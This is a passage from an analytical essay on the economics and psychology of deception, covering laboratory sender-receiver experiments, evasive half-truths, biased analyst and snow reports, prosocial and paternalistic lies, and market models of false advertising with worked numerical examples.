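Over all 100 attacks, his average loss is 0.20. Without announcements, he would guard the north, the strategic attackers would join the 45 going south, and he would lose 0.55 on average. With truthful announcements, he would lose nothing. He therefore gains from listening, but he loses the full 2 whenever he faces a strategic attacker, who thinks as carefully as he does.

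A credulous defender would do the same and lose the same amount. Careful reasoning starts to help only when more than a fifth of attackers are strategic, because the defender should then stop relying on the word "south". If every attacker is strategic, a credulous defender can lose 2 every time, while a careful one can limit his average loss to ⅔ by guarding the north two-thirds of the time, whatever the attackers announce. According to Kartik and colleagues, Crawford's paper was the first to analyse how limited rationality affects communication. Its central lesson is that even a careful target can sensibly believe a message that turns out to be a lie, if enough senders are honest or simple.

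### What believing costs in the laboratory

We can calculate these losses in laboratory games because the experimenter sets the payoffs and records every message. In a survey of experiments with senders and receivers, Blume, Lai and Lim credit Uri Gneezy with starting the literature on lying and deception.

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, had an anonymous target choose between two options, each of which set a payment to him and a payment to a sender. Only the sender knew the amounts. Before he chose, she told him that one of the options would earn him more. In each of three treatments, the option that was better for him was worse for her. About 78% of targets chose the option the sender recommended.

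The experiment varied how much the lie would earn the sender and cost the target. The last three columns of the table apply to a target who always follows the recommendation, one who follows truthful senders, and one who has to pick blindly.

| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Target's loss from it | Senders who lied | Average if he follows | If all senders were truthful | If he picks blindly |
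| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1 | 36% | $5.64 | $6 | $5.50 |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | $13.30 | $15 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | $9.80 | $15 | $10 |

Senders lied half as often in the second treatment as in the first, but targets lost nearly five times as much on average, $1.70 compared with 36 cents. Senders were reluctant to do serious harm to gain a dollar, but about half did so to gain $10.

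Targets who followed the advice earned more on average than they would have by choosing at random in the first two treatments, and slightly less in the third. In the third, where 52% of senders lied, doing the opposite of the advice would have earned a target only 40 cents more on average than following it. But targets didn't know the payments, before or afterwards, so they couldn't tell which treatment they were in. Their trust was reasonable given what people usually say to strangers, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept trusting senders after losing money a few times.

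In other experiments, the target knows how the sender's interests differ from his. Kartik cites Cai and Wang (2006) as an example of *overcommunication*, in which senders reveal more of the truth than they would in equilibrium. A target who listens to such senders can do better than he would with no messages, even where theory predicts that messages will be worthless.

Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2007), in *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender–Receiver Game*, studied why senders tell the truth more often than theory predicts when the two players' interests are opposed. Some participants paid to punish senders who had lied to them. These participants also told the truth more often than predicted when they were senders themselves, while those who let lies go unpunished behaved roughly as the theory predicts. A trusting target is therefore protected partly by the chance that the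 sender objects to lying.

In a game like this with two equally likely states, someone who believes a message that is true half the time does as well as he would with no message, because he is right half the time either way. He does worse than he would with truthful messages, which would make him right every time. He ends up worse off than with no message only if senders lie more than half the time and he keeps believing them.

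### Half-truths, feigned ignorance and silence

The lies in these games are false statements about the state, but people often mislead others without saying anything false. For example, a manager who knows that the board has already refused an employee's promotion can truthfully say that "promotions will be discussed at the next board meeting", which may keep the employee from looking for another job.

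*Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) compared outright lies with three kinds of evasion in three online experiments, with a total of 3,615 participants in Britain. The game used a wheel with 20 segments, 11 red and 9 blue. The target earned £2 for correctly guessing the colour of the selected segment and £1 for a wrong guess. The sender earned £2 if the target guessed red and £1 if the target guessed blue, whatever the segment's actual colour.

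The sender could see the colour of 14 segments, 6 red and 8 blue. The other 6, 5 of them red, were hidden from her. She chose the message only when she saw blue; otherwise it went out automatically. In one group, she could say "blue" or lie and say "red". In the other groups, she could say "blue" or use an evasion. Depending on the group, this meant saying that she didn't know the colour, saying that the segment had been more likely to be red than blue, or staying silent. Senders who really didn't know the colour automatically sent the same evasion, so it was believable.

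About half the senders deceived the target when they could. After allowing for their beliefs and backgrounds, they were about 13 percentage points more likely to use the half-truth or silence than an outright lie, even though they didn't expect these evasions to work better. So experiments that offer only truth or lies probably understate how often people deceive.

Suppose half the senders who see blue lie, and the target believes every "red" message. He also guesses red when the sender says she doesn't know, because 5 of the 6 hidden segments are red. On average, he guesses correctly on 15 out of 20 segments.

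| Situation | Right guesses in 20 | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All senders are truthful | 19 | £1.95 |
| Half lie about blue, and he believes them | 15 | £1.75 |
| All lie about blue, and he believes them | 11 | £1.55 |
| No messages, and he always guesses red | 11 | £1.55 |

When half the senders lie, a credulous target earns 20p less than if they all told the truth, but still 20p more than if they all stayed silent. Even if every sender lied, believing them would leave him no worse off than silence, because he would have guessed red anyway. We can use this game to measure how much a credulous target misses out on when senders don't tell the truth, but it can't produce the kind of loss that the credulous buyer suffered.

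If half the senders evade instead of lying, the target again gets 15 right on average. After an evasion, red and blue are equally likely, so it doesn't matter which he guesses. An evasion can therefore harm him as much as a lie, even if it contains no false statement about the colour.

Targets were most likely to guess red after being told "red". With the same kinds of controls, the rate was about 23 points lower after a claim of ignorance, 13 points lower after the half-truth and 25 points lower after silence. But targets expected senders to deceive equally often in every group, so Alempaki and colleagues conclude that many targets gave too much weight to the literal wording.

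I think the comparison with outright lies is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Senders say "red" on all 6 visible red segments, and some also say it on the 8 visible blue ones, so guessing red is the better reply unless more than 75% of senders lie. Senders give the evasive message on the 6 hidden segments, 5 red and 1 blue, and some also give it on the 8 visible blue ones, so guessing red is better only if fewer than 50% of senders evade. A rational target who expects 60% of senders to deceive should therefore believe "red" but guess blue after an evasion.

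The comparison between the half-truth and silence doesn't have this problem, because both come with the same segments and should have the same effect on a rational target who expects equal deception. But the half-truth raised guesses of red by about 13 points. It only repeated a fact about the wheel that everyone knew, so targets apparently guessed red more often just because the message pointed to it.

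Alempaki and colleagues also estimated how these choices affected targets' earnings by matching each target with about 300 senders on a computer. Targets earned more than they would have by ignoring the messages and guessing red 11 times in 20, though this benchmark is slightly low because always guessing red would have earned more than mixing guesses. Overall, evasions left targets no worse off than lies did. But targets did worse with outright lies and half-truths when the segment was blue, because these were more persuasive. When it was red, they did worse with silence and claims of ignorance, because they too often distrusted senders who really didn't know.

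Both mistakes cost £1 in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, one may cost far more than the other, as when buying a house with a hidden fault costs more than passing up a sound one.

Whether silence can deceive depends on what the target knows about the sender. Kartik considers an adviser who can withhold information at no cost and always wants her client to believe that the state is as high as possible. In the equilibria Kartik describes, the client responds to silence or vagueness by assuming the lowest state consistent with what she has said. If she says that the state is above 0.3, he treats it as exactly 0.3, so she gains nothing by being vague. This works because he knows that she knows the state. In the wheel game, some senders were uninformed, so the others could pass for uninformed by staying silent. A firm can hide bad test results in the same way if customers don't know whether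 it has run any tests.

When Alempaki and colleagues told senders that the target would later learn whether they had known the colour, the share who used silence to deceive fell from 54% to 45%. The two experiments took place seven weeks apart, so other differences may have contributed, but the drop suggests that some people prefer silence partly because nobody can prove they were hiding anything.

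### Investors and analysts

Outside the laboratory, we can often observe a claim and what people did next, but not what they would have earned otherwise. Stock recommendations are one example. Kartik and colleagues cite research suggesting that analysts are too optimistic because they may want to win investment-banking business for their firm, generate trading commissions, or please the managers who give them information.

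Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued recommendations. Large traders discounted the advice, buying after a "strong buy", not reacting to a "buy", and selling after a "hold". Small traders took the advice literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and not reacting to "hold". Large traders discounted recommendations even more when the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares.

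This is close to the market that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani describe, where one group corrects for inflated language and another believes it. But the size of a trade is only a rough guide to who made it, and small investors may have had other reasons to buy. Looking into an analyst's conflicts of interest may also not be worth the time for someone with a few hundred dollars at stake.

The trading pattern doesn't show how much small investors lost either. Suppose an investor believes a "buy" recommendation that really means "hold". If the share price already allows for the exaggeration, he pays a fair price for an ordinary share and loses little beyond the trading fee and perhaps some diversification. If optimistic buyers have pushed the price up, he may lose much more. To measure his loss, we would have to compare the returns on what he bought with the returns on what he would otherwise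 have held.

### Snow reports

*Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) measures false claims without inspecting each one, by comparing ski resorts' snow reports with government weather data. Resorts reported 23% more new natural snow at weekends, when more people can decide at short notice to go skiing, but the government data showed no such pattern. Resorts with more to gain from exaggerating did it more.

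This is strong evidence that resorts exaggerate, because snow doesn't fall more heavily on Saturdays, but it is much weaker evidence that skiers are harmed. If every resort inflated its weekend reports by 23%, an experienced skier could divide by 1.23 and lose nothing, like the client who knows his adviser's formula. A skier who didn't know about the practice might drive for hours to slopes with less snow than he expected.

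Even an experienced skier would find it hard to discount resorts' claims correctly when the resorts exaggerate by different amounts. If he discounted every claim equally, he would trust the worst offenders too much and the honest resorts too little. The honest resorts would also lose customers because of his mistakes.

Late in the study, a new feature in an iPhone app made it easier for skiers to share actual conditions, and resorts' exaggeration fell sharply, especially where phone reception was good. This suggests that the resorts had expected their false reports to bring in customers. Measuring the harm would require knowing how many skiers changed their plans because of a false report and how much worse their day was than the one they would otherwise have had.

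### Health claims and lost sales

Purchases come closer to measuring what people lose. Rao and Wang (2017), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, studied products whose makers had settled with the FTC over false health claims. After the companies stopped making the claims, the products' monthly revenue fell by 12% to 67%. The claims had therefore probably changed what many people bought, which is the FTC's test of whether a claim is material.

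Lost revenue isn't the same as harm to customers. Suppose a false claim makes everyone value a $4 box of cereal at $1 more than it is worth to them. If 100 people buy it with the claim and 80 would buy it at the same price without the claim, removing the claim cuts revenue by 20%, or $80.

The 80 people who buy either way lose nothing by this measure, since they pay $4 for a product worth at least $4 to them. The other 20 pay $4 for something worth between $3 and $4 to them. If their valuations are spread evenly over that range, they lose 50 cents each on average, or $10 in total. The harm is only an eighth of the fall in revenue, because these 20 customers still get cereal worth $3.50 to them on average.

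The loss depends heavily on how much the claim inflated what people thought the product was worth. Suppose the same 20 customers had overvalued the box by $3 and their true valuations ran evenly from $1 to $4. They would lose $1.50 each on average, or $30 in total, while revenue would fall by the same $80. Distinguishing between these cases requires information about how much customers valued the product itself, as well as sales before and after the claim.

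Sales may also have fallen partly because of bad publicity from the settlement, or because some customers wanted to punish the company. That would make the deception look more influential than it was. Other customers may have kept believing the claim after the company stopped making it, which would have the opposite effect. If the claim had let the company charge more, even the 80 people who would have bought the cereal anyway would have lost money.

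When people believe a false health claim, the price of the product may be the smallest part of their loss. Someone who drinks pomegranate juice because he believes it prevents heart disease wastes a few dollars a week. If he also puts off seeing a doctor about chest pains, he could lose far more, and sales data would not show that loss.

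## Can deception leave its target better off?

A misleading report saved the farmer from drilling for oil, but only because the honest alternative told him just part of the truth. If the sender could have told the whole truth and been believed, a lie that changes what the target does must harm him under two conditions: his payoff depends only on the facts and his own action, and he does what is best for him. Both conditions can fail, because people suffer from what they believe as well as from what happens to them, and they don't always do what they think is best. If either condition fails, the theorem that free information can't lower an informed target's average payoff also no longer holds.

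### Painful truths

Deception can leave its target better off by sparing him dread. Suppose a man is tested for an illness that nobody can treat, and his dread lowers his welfare by 10 times the probability he gives to being ill. If he is ill and the doctor tells him so, he loses 10. If she tells him he is fine and he believes her, he loses nothing, so the lie leaves him 10 better off for as long as he believes it. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) cites research showing that some doctors misrepresent a prognosis to comfort patients in their final weeks.

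The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2004), and Botond Kőszegi in work from the same decade, modelled cases like this by including the patient's hopes and fears in his payoff.

Once patients know that doctors tell kind lies, the lies make healthy patients worse off. Suppose doctors tell half of their ill patients the truth and tell the other half that they are fine. Out of 100 patients, 10 hear that they are ill and 90 hear that they are fine, although 10 of the 90 are ill. An informed patient who hears good news therefore still gives illness a probability of 1/9, and his dread lowers his welfare by about 1.1. Each of the 10 deceived patients is 8.9 better off than if he had heard the truth. Each of the 80 healthy patients is 1.1 worse off because he can't quite believe the good news, so the total loss exactly equals the total gain.

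The two cancel out because dread rises in proportion to the probability, p. Some people can easily ignore a small risk but find near-certainty unbearable. Their loss from dread might be 10 × p². Others suffer most from not knowing, and their loss might be 10 × √p. The table shows the average loss for informed patients of each kind.

| What doctors do | 10 × p | 10 × p² | 10 × √p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
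| Tell every patient the truth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tell half of the ill patients that they are fine | 2.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Tell nobody anything | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The patient in the middle column reasons perfectly and knows how doctors behave, yet getting information makes him worse off on average. Deception leaves him better off than the truth would, but he would be better off still if the doctor told him nothing.

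Doctors may find it hard to stay silent, however. A kind doctor will want to tell a healthy patient that he is well, since that would reduce his dread from 0.4 to zero. If doctors always do this, patients learn that silence means illness and all end up knowing the truth, so a patient who would rather not know has to avoid the test.

The example also assumes that the truth is useless to him. If he would have used it to put his affairs in order or make peace with his brother, and that was worth more than 10 to him, the comforting lie harmed him on balance.

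A falsely reassured patient may lose something even if the truth would not have changed what he did. Fehige and Wessels argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* (2019) that most people want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs about most things. In their theory, a person's welfare is the fulfilment of his desires, so a false belief in itself makes someone with this desire worse off, even if he never finds out. They give the example of Mary, who wants to stay in touch with her real life. While she is asleep, someone permanently connects her to a machine that gives her endless pleasure. She will never know, but her desire is unfulfilled. Likewise, the patient is wrong about something that probably matters to him a great deal.

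How much this harms him depends on how strong the desire is and how long it goes unfulfilled. A twenty-year false belief about one's marriage should count for much more than a false belief about a surprise party. Fehige and Wessels also accept that other desires can outweigh this one. If the harm of being deceived is 4 on the scale where the patient's dread is 10, the lie still leaves him 6 better off. They also think some people may not have the desire. A patient who has asked his doctor to spare him any bad news probably lacks it when it comes to his health.

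They sketch an argument that everyone with a false belief must want not to have it. Roughly, the argument is that a belief is a state that tends to match the facts, and a person's tendencies are his desires. They are right not to rely on it, because a person can tend to catch colds without wanting to.

Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can reject the objection, because an undiscovered lie feels just like the truth. But they must also accept that Mary lost nothing when she was connected to the machine.

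### Lies that overcome weak will

A coach's client has a bad back. If he did a month of exercises, the effort would lower his welfare by 1 now and the benefit would raise it by 1.5 later. But when he decides, he counts later benefits at half their value, so the 1.5 counts as only 0.75 and he does nothing. If the coach tells him the benefit is 2.4 and he believes her, he counts it as 1.2 and does the exercises.

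The lie leaves the client 0.5 better off (1.5 − 1) by a long-run measure, which weights now and later equally, but 0.25 worse off (0.75 − 1) by the measure he used when deciding. Sobel's result predicts that loss, since the client acted on the second measure. So whether the coach harmed him depends on which measure we take as his welfare.

One argument for the long-run measure is that he uses it himself on other days. If she asks him the day before, he counts both the effort and the benefit at half, because both are in the future. The exercises are then worth ½ × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25 to him, so he wants to do them tomorrow. He changes his mind only when tomorrow comes. On the other hand, the man deciding now is the one who has to make the effort, and his impatience may reflect how much he cares about the future. We can't determine from the arithmetic which of his preferences should count.

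The coach may also have misjudged him. Suppose another client weighs the present and future equally but has a milder back problem, so the exercises bring him only half the usual benefit. When the coach tells him truthfully that the usual benefit is 1.5, he expects 0.75 and refuses. When she says it is 2.4, he expects 1.2 and agrees. He responds as the weak-willed client does, but the lie leaves him 0.25 worse off by any measure. If she can't tell such clients apart, lying to all of them helps on average only if more than a third are weak-willed.

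A sender can sometimes see a target's interests better than the target does. Fehige and Wessels point out that people can be wrong about what they want, and that somebody else may see it more clearly. But they warn that businesses deceive people about their own desires "on an industrial scale". A coach who charges by the session has a financial incentive to believe that her clients lack willpower.

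She could find out by asking them a day ahead and telling the truth. The weak-willed client would say yes, and the one with the milder problem would say no. She might then not need to lie, because if the weak-willed client left a deposit worth more than 0.25 to him, which he would lose by not turning up, he would do the exercises without believing anything false.

People who know that they are weak-willed may also prefer to stay ignorant, as the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000. Suppose the benefit of the exercises is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.9. If the client learns which, he does them only when it is 2.9, and his average long-run gain is ½ × 1.9 = 0.95. If he doesn't find out, he expects 2.2, which he counts as 1.1, so he does the exercises in either case and gains 1.2 on average. A coach who knows the benefit and keeps quiet deceives him under Sobel's broad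 definition whenever he would have believed her. But he can know exactly what she is doing and might well thank her for it.

It's often harder to tell whether the target would make poor use of the truth. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) quotes the case of a supervisor whose honest feedback might damage a struggling employee's confidence and future performance. If the employee would give up on work that was still worth the effort, the supervisor is in the same position as the coach. If he would use the criticism to improve, or to look for a job that suits him better, a white lie would harm him.

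### Lies that earn the target money

In laboratory experiments, the payoffs can be set so that a lie earns its target more money. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguish *altruistic* white lies, which help someone else at the liar's expense, from *Pareto* white lies, which help both. Many of their participants wouldn't tell even a Pareto white lie, although it would have left both players with more money. A smaller but still noticeable share told lies that cost them a little and helped the other player a lot.

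Reluctance to tell Pareto white lies is common but not universal. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* reviews experiments on this reluctance, including two that did not find it, one by Lightle (2013) and one by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues (2015). When senders refuse to tell such lies, the target receives less money than if they had lied.

Levine and Schweitzer studied how people treat someone who has told such a lie. In their first experiment, a computer tossed a coin, which landed on heads. The sender knew this and told the target either "heads" or "tails". The target then chose one of the two without knowing what either would pay. If he chose heads, the sender received $2 and he received nothing. If he chose tails, the sender received $1.75 and he received $1. A sender who said "tails" was therefore lying at her own expense to help him.

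The 121 participants were all targets, and 89% of them followed what the sender told them. They then learned what she had known and played a second game with her. Each participant had $1 to keep or pass to the sender. If passed, the dollar grew to $3, and she could keep it all or return half. Of the participants she had lied to, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those she had told the truth.

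Gratitude doesn't explain all of this. In another experiment, participants had seen only how the sender treated someone else, and 39% passed their money to a sender who had told a helpful lie, compared with 21% for one who had told the selfish truth. Lies also won trust when they benefited both players instead of costing the sender money. In that case, 59% trusted the liar and 36% trusted a sender who had told the truth.

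The target of these lies presumably follows the message because he assumes that the right answer pays better. In this game it pays worse, so the lie about the coin cancels out his mistake about the payments. The rules don't let the sender explain the payments, but if she could, the target would earn the same dollar without being deceived. Outside the laboratory, the sender can often explain, and when she can, she needs some other reason to lie.

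### When the target finds out

The client with the bad back will probably notice that the exercises brought him a benefit of 1.5, not the 2.4 his coach claimed, and he may conclude that she exaggerates by 60%. Suppose she then recommends a second course of exercises whose true benefit is 2.4, and says so. He would have done them if he had trusted her, but he takes her 2.4 to mean 1.5 and refuses. By the long-run measure he loses 1.4, almost three times what he gained from her first lie.

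A well-known experiment by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) seems to support this worry. As Levine and Schweitzer describe it, breaking someone's trust did lasting damage when deception was involved. But they object that earlier experiments of this kind, including that one, studied selfish lies. People may have stopped trusting the liar because she was selfish and not because she lied. (Maurice Schweitzer is an author of both papers, so he is partly criticising his own work.)

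To separate the two explanations, Levine and Schweitzer varied the payments so that the lie helped the other player in some cases and the truth did in others. Participants watched what a sender did, then decided whether to pass her their money.

| What the sender did | She told the truth | She lied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helped the other player | 47% passed | 48% passed |
| Helped herself | 26% passed | 24% passed |

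Helping had a large effect on whether participants passed their money, while lying had almost none. Participants did rate senders who lied as somewhat less trustworthy on a questionnaire.

Passing someone money mostly tests whether we think she will treat us well, which is different from believing what she says. The coach's client has a problem only with believing what the coach says. Levine and Schweitzer tested this kind of trust with a new game, in which a player claims that the amount of money in a jar is odd or even. The participant can rely on this claim or check it. He gets $1.50 if he relies on a true claim, nothing if he relies on a false one, and $1 if he checks.

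Before playing, each participant learned how the other player had behaved towards four earlier partners. The other player had either told all four the truth or lied to all four, and each lie was meant to raise the partner's payment from 25 cents to $1. Only 37% of participants relied on the claim of a player who had told these helpful lies, compared with 57% for an honest player. In the money-passing game, by contrast, 57% trusted the helpful liar and 40% trusted the honest player.

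So a narrower version of Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow's worry still stands. People may go on liking and trusting someone who lies for their benefit while becoming less willing to take her word. The helpful liar missed the chance to earn a reputation for honesty, but participants relied on her claim no less than on a stranger's. In a pilot study where participants knew nothing about the other player, 31% relied on that player's claim, which is not significantly different from the 37% who relied on the helpful liar's.

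A rough calculation suggests how much this might cost. Suppose the liar's later claims are all true. About 20 more people in every 100 check her claims than check an honest player's, and each of them loses 50 cents, an average loss of 10 cents per person for each claim. Her four lies were worth $3 in total to the people she told them to, so 30 later claims of this size, each to one person, would cancel that out. With higher stakes, one claim could be enough. A patient who knows that his doctor tells comforting lies may not believe her when she says, truthfully, that he doesn't need an operation.

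### Guessing what someone would want

The senders in those games knew what would help, because everyone prefers a dollar to nothing. But a friend who praises a bad presentation doesn't know whether the speaker would rather have comfort or criticism. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) calls a lie paternalistic if the liar means to help but has to make assumptions about what is best for the target. Its seven studies, with 2,260 participants, found that people appreciate lies with a clear benefit but hold paternalistic lies against the liar.

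They used the coin game again, with senders who had nothing to gain either way. Matthew Lupoli describes the experiments in detail in his dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018). In some groups, the lie left the target clearly better off, with two lottery tickets instead of one. In others, the lie and the truth led to different options that people on average found about equally attractive, such as a chance of $10 today and a chance of $30 in three months. The experimenters varied which option went with the lie. Targets then learned what the sender had done and rated her moral character from 1 to 7.

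| What was at stake | Rating after the truth | Rating after a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ticket or two, first study | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| 50% chance of $1, or 25% chance of $2.25 | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| McDonald's or Whole Foods gift card | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| One ticket or two, third study | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| $10 today, or $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 |

The differences favouring the clearly helpful lies are small, and neither is statistically significant. The penalties for paternalistic lies are much larger. Targets tended to doubt that the liar meant well, feel that she had violated their autonomy, and think she had guessed their preferences wrongly.

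Senders saw it differently. In a pilot study by Lupoli and his coauthors, 44 of 148 senders lied. On average, those 44 agreed that they had chosen the message they believed was best for the target, with a score of 5.32 out of 7. In the main experiments, a computer played the sender, but the researchers led every participant to believe the sender was a person.

Targets had some reason to be suspicious. Because the two options were about equally attractive on average, a sender who knew nothing about her target couldn't expect a lie to help him more than the truth would. A friend who knows him well may have better grounds for expecting a lie to help. Lupoli and his coauthors accept that some lies are more paternalistic than others, and that someone who has already discussed a colleague's preference for blunt criticism or encouragement has less guessing to do.

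Moral ratings measure what targets think of the liar, not how well off the targets are. One of the experiments comes closer to measuring welfare. Before coming to the laboratory, participants said whether they preferred $10 immediately or $30 in three months. In the game, the sender's message alone determined which of these they had a chance to win, so the lie couldn't lead them into a bad decision. They then rated their satisfaction with the outcome from 1 to 7.

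Targets who got the option they preferred averaged 5.70 in satisfaction, compared with 4.33 for the others. Those who were told the truth averaged 5.49, compared with 4.65 for those who were lied to. Being lied to therefore reduced satisfaction about 60% as much as getting the wrong option did. The reduction was about the same whether or not targets got what they wanted.

This result fits Fehige and Wessels's claim that people want to avoid being deceived for its own sake, but doesn't establish it. The targets knew about the lie and no longer held the false belief when they rated their satisfaction. Their ratings therefore measure how they felt about having been deceived, a feeling they would not have had if the lie had gone undiscovered.

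Explaining the lie helped the liar only a little. In a further experiment, some senders added the message "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want". Targets rated liars who sent this message as more moral than liars who gave no explanation (4.74 compared with 4.31). But when targets could take up to $10 from the sender's possible bonus, the explanation did not significantly change how much they took. With or without it, they took more from liars than from honest senders, on average $1.97 compared with $1.23.

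## What happens when prices, rivals and rules respond to deception?

Under Good's theorem, free information can't lower the recipient's average payoff if nobody else acts differently because of it. In markets and contracts, other people do react, so the truth can leave its target worse off than ignorance would, and sometimes worse off than a lie would.

### News that prevents insurance

Two farmers live on opposite banks of a river that will flood one bank this year, each with probability ½. A dry farm yields 49 tonnes of grain and a flooded one yields 1. Each farmer's payoff is the square root of the grain he ends up with, so each extra tonne adds less than the one before. Without an agreement, each farmer's expected payoff is ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4. If they agree beforehand to split their harvests equally, each gets 25 tonnes for certain and a payoff of 5, so they make the agreement.

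Now suppose that, before the farmers sign, a reliable forecaster announces which bank will flood. The farmer on the other bank refuses to sign, and each farmer's average, calculated before the announcement, falls to 4. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971, and it is named after him.

A forecaster who knows the answer but claims not to know it deceives both farmers by Sobel's definition, and raises their average payoff from 4 to 5. In the state that actually occurs, she raises one farmer's payoff from 1 to 5 and lowers the other's from 7 to 5. The gain depends on the farmers being equally uncertain, which any confident forecast would end. If she named the wrong bank and both believed her, the farmer who thought he was safe would refuse to sign, and the average would again be 4.

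Sobel's proof that strong deception never helps the target doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the target's payoff depends only on the state and his own action. Here his payoff also depends on whether his neighbour signs.

The payoffs also depend on what the neighbour knows. Suppose only the farmer on the east bank sees the forecast. If his neighbour knows this, he reasons that the eastern farmer will sign only when the east bank is about to flood, so he refuses, and both average 4. If the neighbour doesn't know, the eastern farmer signs when he is going to be flooded and refuses when he isn't, which gives him an average of ½ × 5 + ½ × 7 = 6. His neighbour's average drops to 3.

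In 1991, the mathematician Abraham Neyman proved that information can't hurt a player if the others don't know he has it. The others behave as they would have anyway, so Good's reasoning applies.

### Competing sellers

Truthful claims can also hurt buyers by raising prices. In *How Limiting Deceptive Practices Harms Consumers*, Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino (2015) study a buyer who knows that one of two sellers has the better product, but not which one. Suppose the better product is worth $10 to him and the other $6, and neither costs anything to make. An authority fines any seller who passes off the worse product as the better one.

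If the fine is $4 or more, the low-quality seller doesn't imitate her rival, so the buyer can tell the products apart. The high-quality seller charges $4, which is how much more her product is worth to him. If she charged more, he would take the other product, which its seller would give away rather than lose the buyer. He buys the better product and comes out $6 ahead.

With no fine, both sellers claim high quality and the buyer can't tell who is lying. Either product is worth $8 to him on average, so he takes the cheaper one. The sellers undercut each other until the price reaches zero, which leaves him with $8 on average. Even if he gets the worse product, it is worth $6 to him and free, so he keeps as much as he would have if both sellers had been honest.

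| Fine | Price he pays | What he keeps on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $8 |
| $1 | $1 | $7 |
| $3 | $3 | $5 |
| $4 or more | $4, for the better product | $6 |

A small fine harms the buyer because the lying seller has to charge at least enough to cover it, and the honest seller then charges the same price. The buyer is worse off with a fine between $2 and $4 than with no fine or with a fine that stops the lies.

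The false claim still damages him in Sobel's sense, because with both prices at zero, a confession would have led him to choose the $10 product. But this comparison changes only one message and holds prices fixed, whereas a ban on lying also changes prices.

The result depends on the sellers undercutting each other. If both claimed high quality but kept the price at $8, the buyer would gain nothing and would prefer the truth. Piccolo and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model fails at the highest price, but report that the result holds in a related model where advertising costs depend on how intensively sellers advertise.

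The result also reverses when there is only one seller, who is equally likely to have either product. With no fine she charges $8, and with a fine of $4 or more she charges $10 or $6, depending on quality. Either way, the buyer gains nothing on average. A $2 fine is best for him. A seller with the better product can then charge only $8, because at any higher price a seller with the worse one would profit by copying her and paying the fine. The buyer gains $2 when quality is high, so he gains $1 on average.

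The model also takes product quality as given. With no fine, both sellers earn nothing, so neither would have a reason to spend money on improving its product.

### A single seller

A monopolist's lies can still benefit buyers if their tastes differ, because the firm then can't charge each buyer exactly what the product is worth to them. *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) gives an example, restated here in dollars. Buyers' values for a basic product are spread evenly between $0 and $100. High quality adds $150 to every buyer's value. The firm's product is high quality half the time, and production costs nothing.

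If the firm always tells the truth, it charges $50 for low quality, and half of the potential buyers buy. It charges $150 for high quality, and all of them buy. Counting those who don't buy, the average gain per potential buyer is $12.50 for low quality and $50 for high quality.

Now suppose the authority sets a moderate fine, and the firm lies half the time when its quality is low. A claim of high quality is then true two-thirds of the time, so buyers expect it to add $100 to the product's value. The firm can charge only $100 when it makes the claim, even if the claim is true.

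| Case | How often | Average gain if the firm never lies | Average gain with some lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | 50% | $50 | $100 |
| Low quality, falsely advertised | 25% | $12.50 | −$50 |
| Low quality, admitted | 25% | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| All cases | 100% | $31.25 | $40.63 |

When the firm lies some of the time about low quality, buyers gain 30% more on average than with full honesty. But deceived buyers do $62.50 worse on average than if the firm had admitted the low quality, a loss that Rhodes and Wilson call the *persuasion effect*. The opposing *price effect* is the $50 that each buyer of a high-quality product saves because buyers trust the firm's claims less. If the firm lied every time its quality was low, buyers would gain $38.28 on average, so they do better when it lies sometimes than when it always or never does.

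The price effect outweighs the persuasion effect here because everybody buys when the expected quality is high enough, and the price then falls by a dollar for every dollar that buyers' expectations fall. If high quality added only $80, the price would fall by 50 cents for each dollar. The same amount of lying would then reduce the average gain from $26.50 to $25.17, and the authority should eliminate it. In general, Rhodes and Wilson find that buyers benefit from more lying when both quality levels are higher and good products are more common. They warn that the persuasion effect often outweighs the price effect when the low-quality product is dangerous.

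They give the maker of Nurofen as a possible example. It sold four painkillers for specific kinds of pain at twice the price of its normal product, although the products were effectively identical. Australia fined the company A$6 million, far less than the estimated A$45 million it earned from the practice, but they suggest that the fine could have been about right, depending on the market. The case for leniency seems weak unless doubts about such claims also made better painkillers cheaper, because otherwise buyers paid double and got nothing in return.

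Rhodes and Wilson also let the firm pay to improve its product. With no fine, high quality earns nothing extra, so the firm never invests and buyers always get low quality. A zero fine is therefore never best for buyers, though a fine that allows some lying can be. A higher fine can even make lies more common, because it makes claims more believable, partly by encouraging investment, and so makes false claims more profitable.

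These results assume that buyers learn nothing about quality from the price. When Rhodes and Wilson drop this assumption and assume that high quality costs slightly more to produce, one standard way of choosing between equilibria rules out intermediate amounts of lying. Buyers may still do better if the authority permits all false claims than if it stops them all.

Before a firm knows its product's quality, no fine gives it a higher expected profit than one large enough to stop all lying, because it can then charge the full price for a good product. An industry that regulates itself might therefore choose penalties harsher than is best for its customers. By contrast, *Regulating Product Communication* finds that fines on false claims may leave both high- and low-quality firms worse off.

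### Buyers who believe the advertisements

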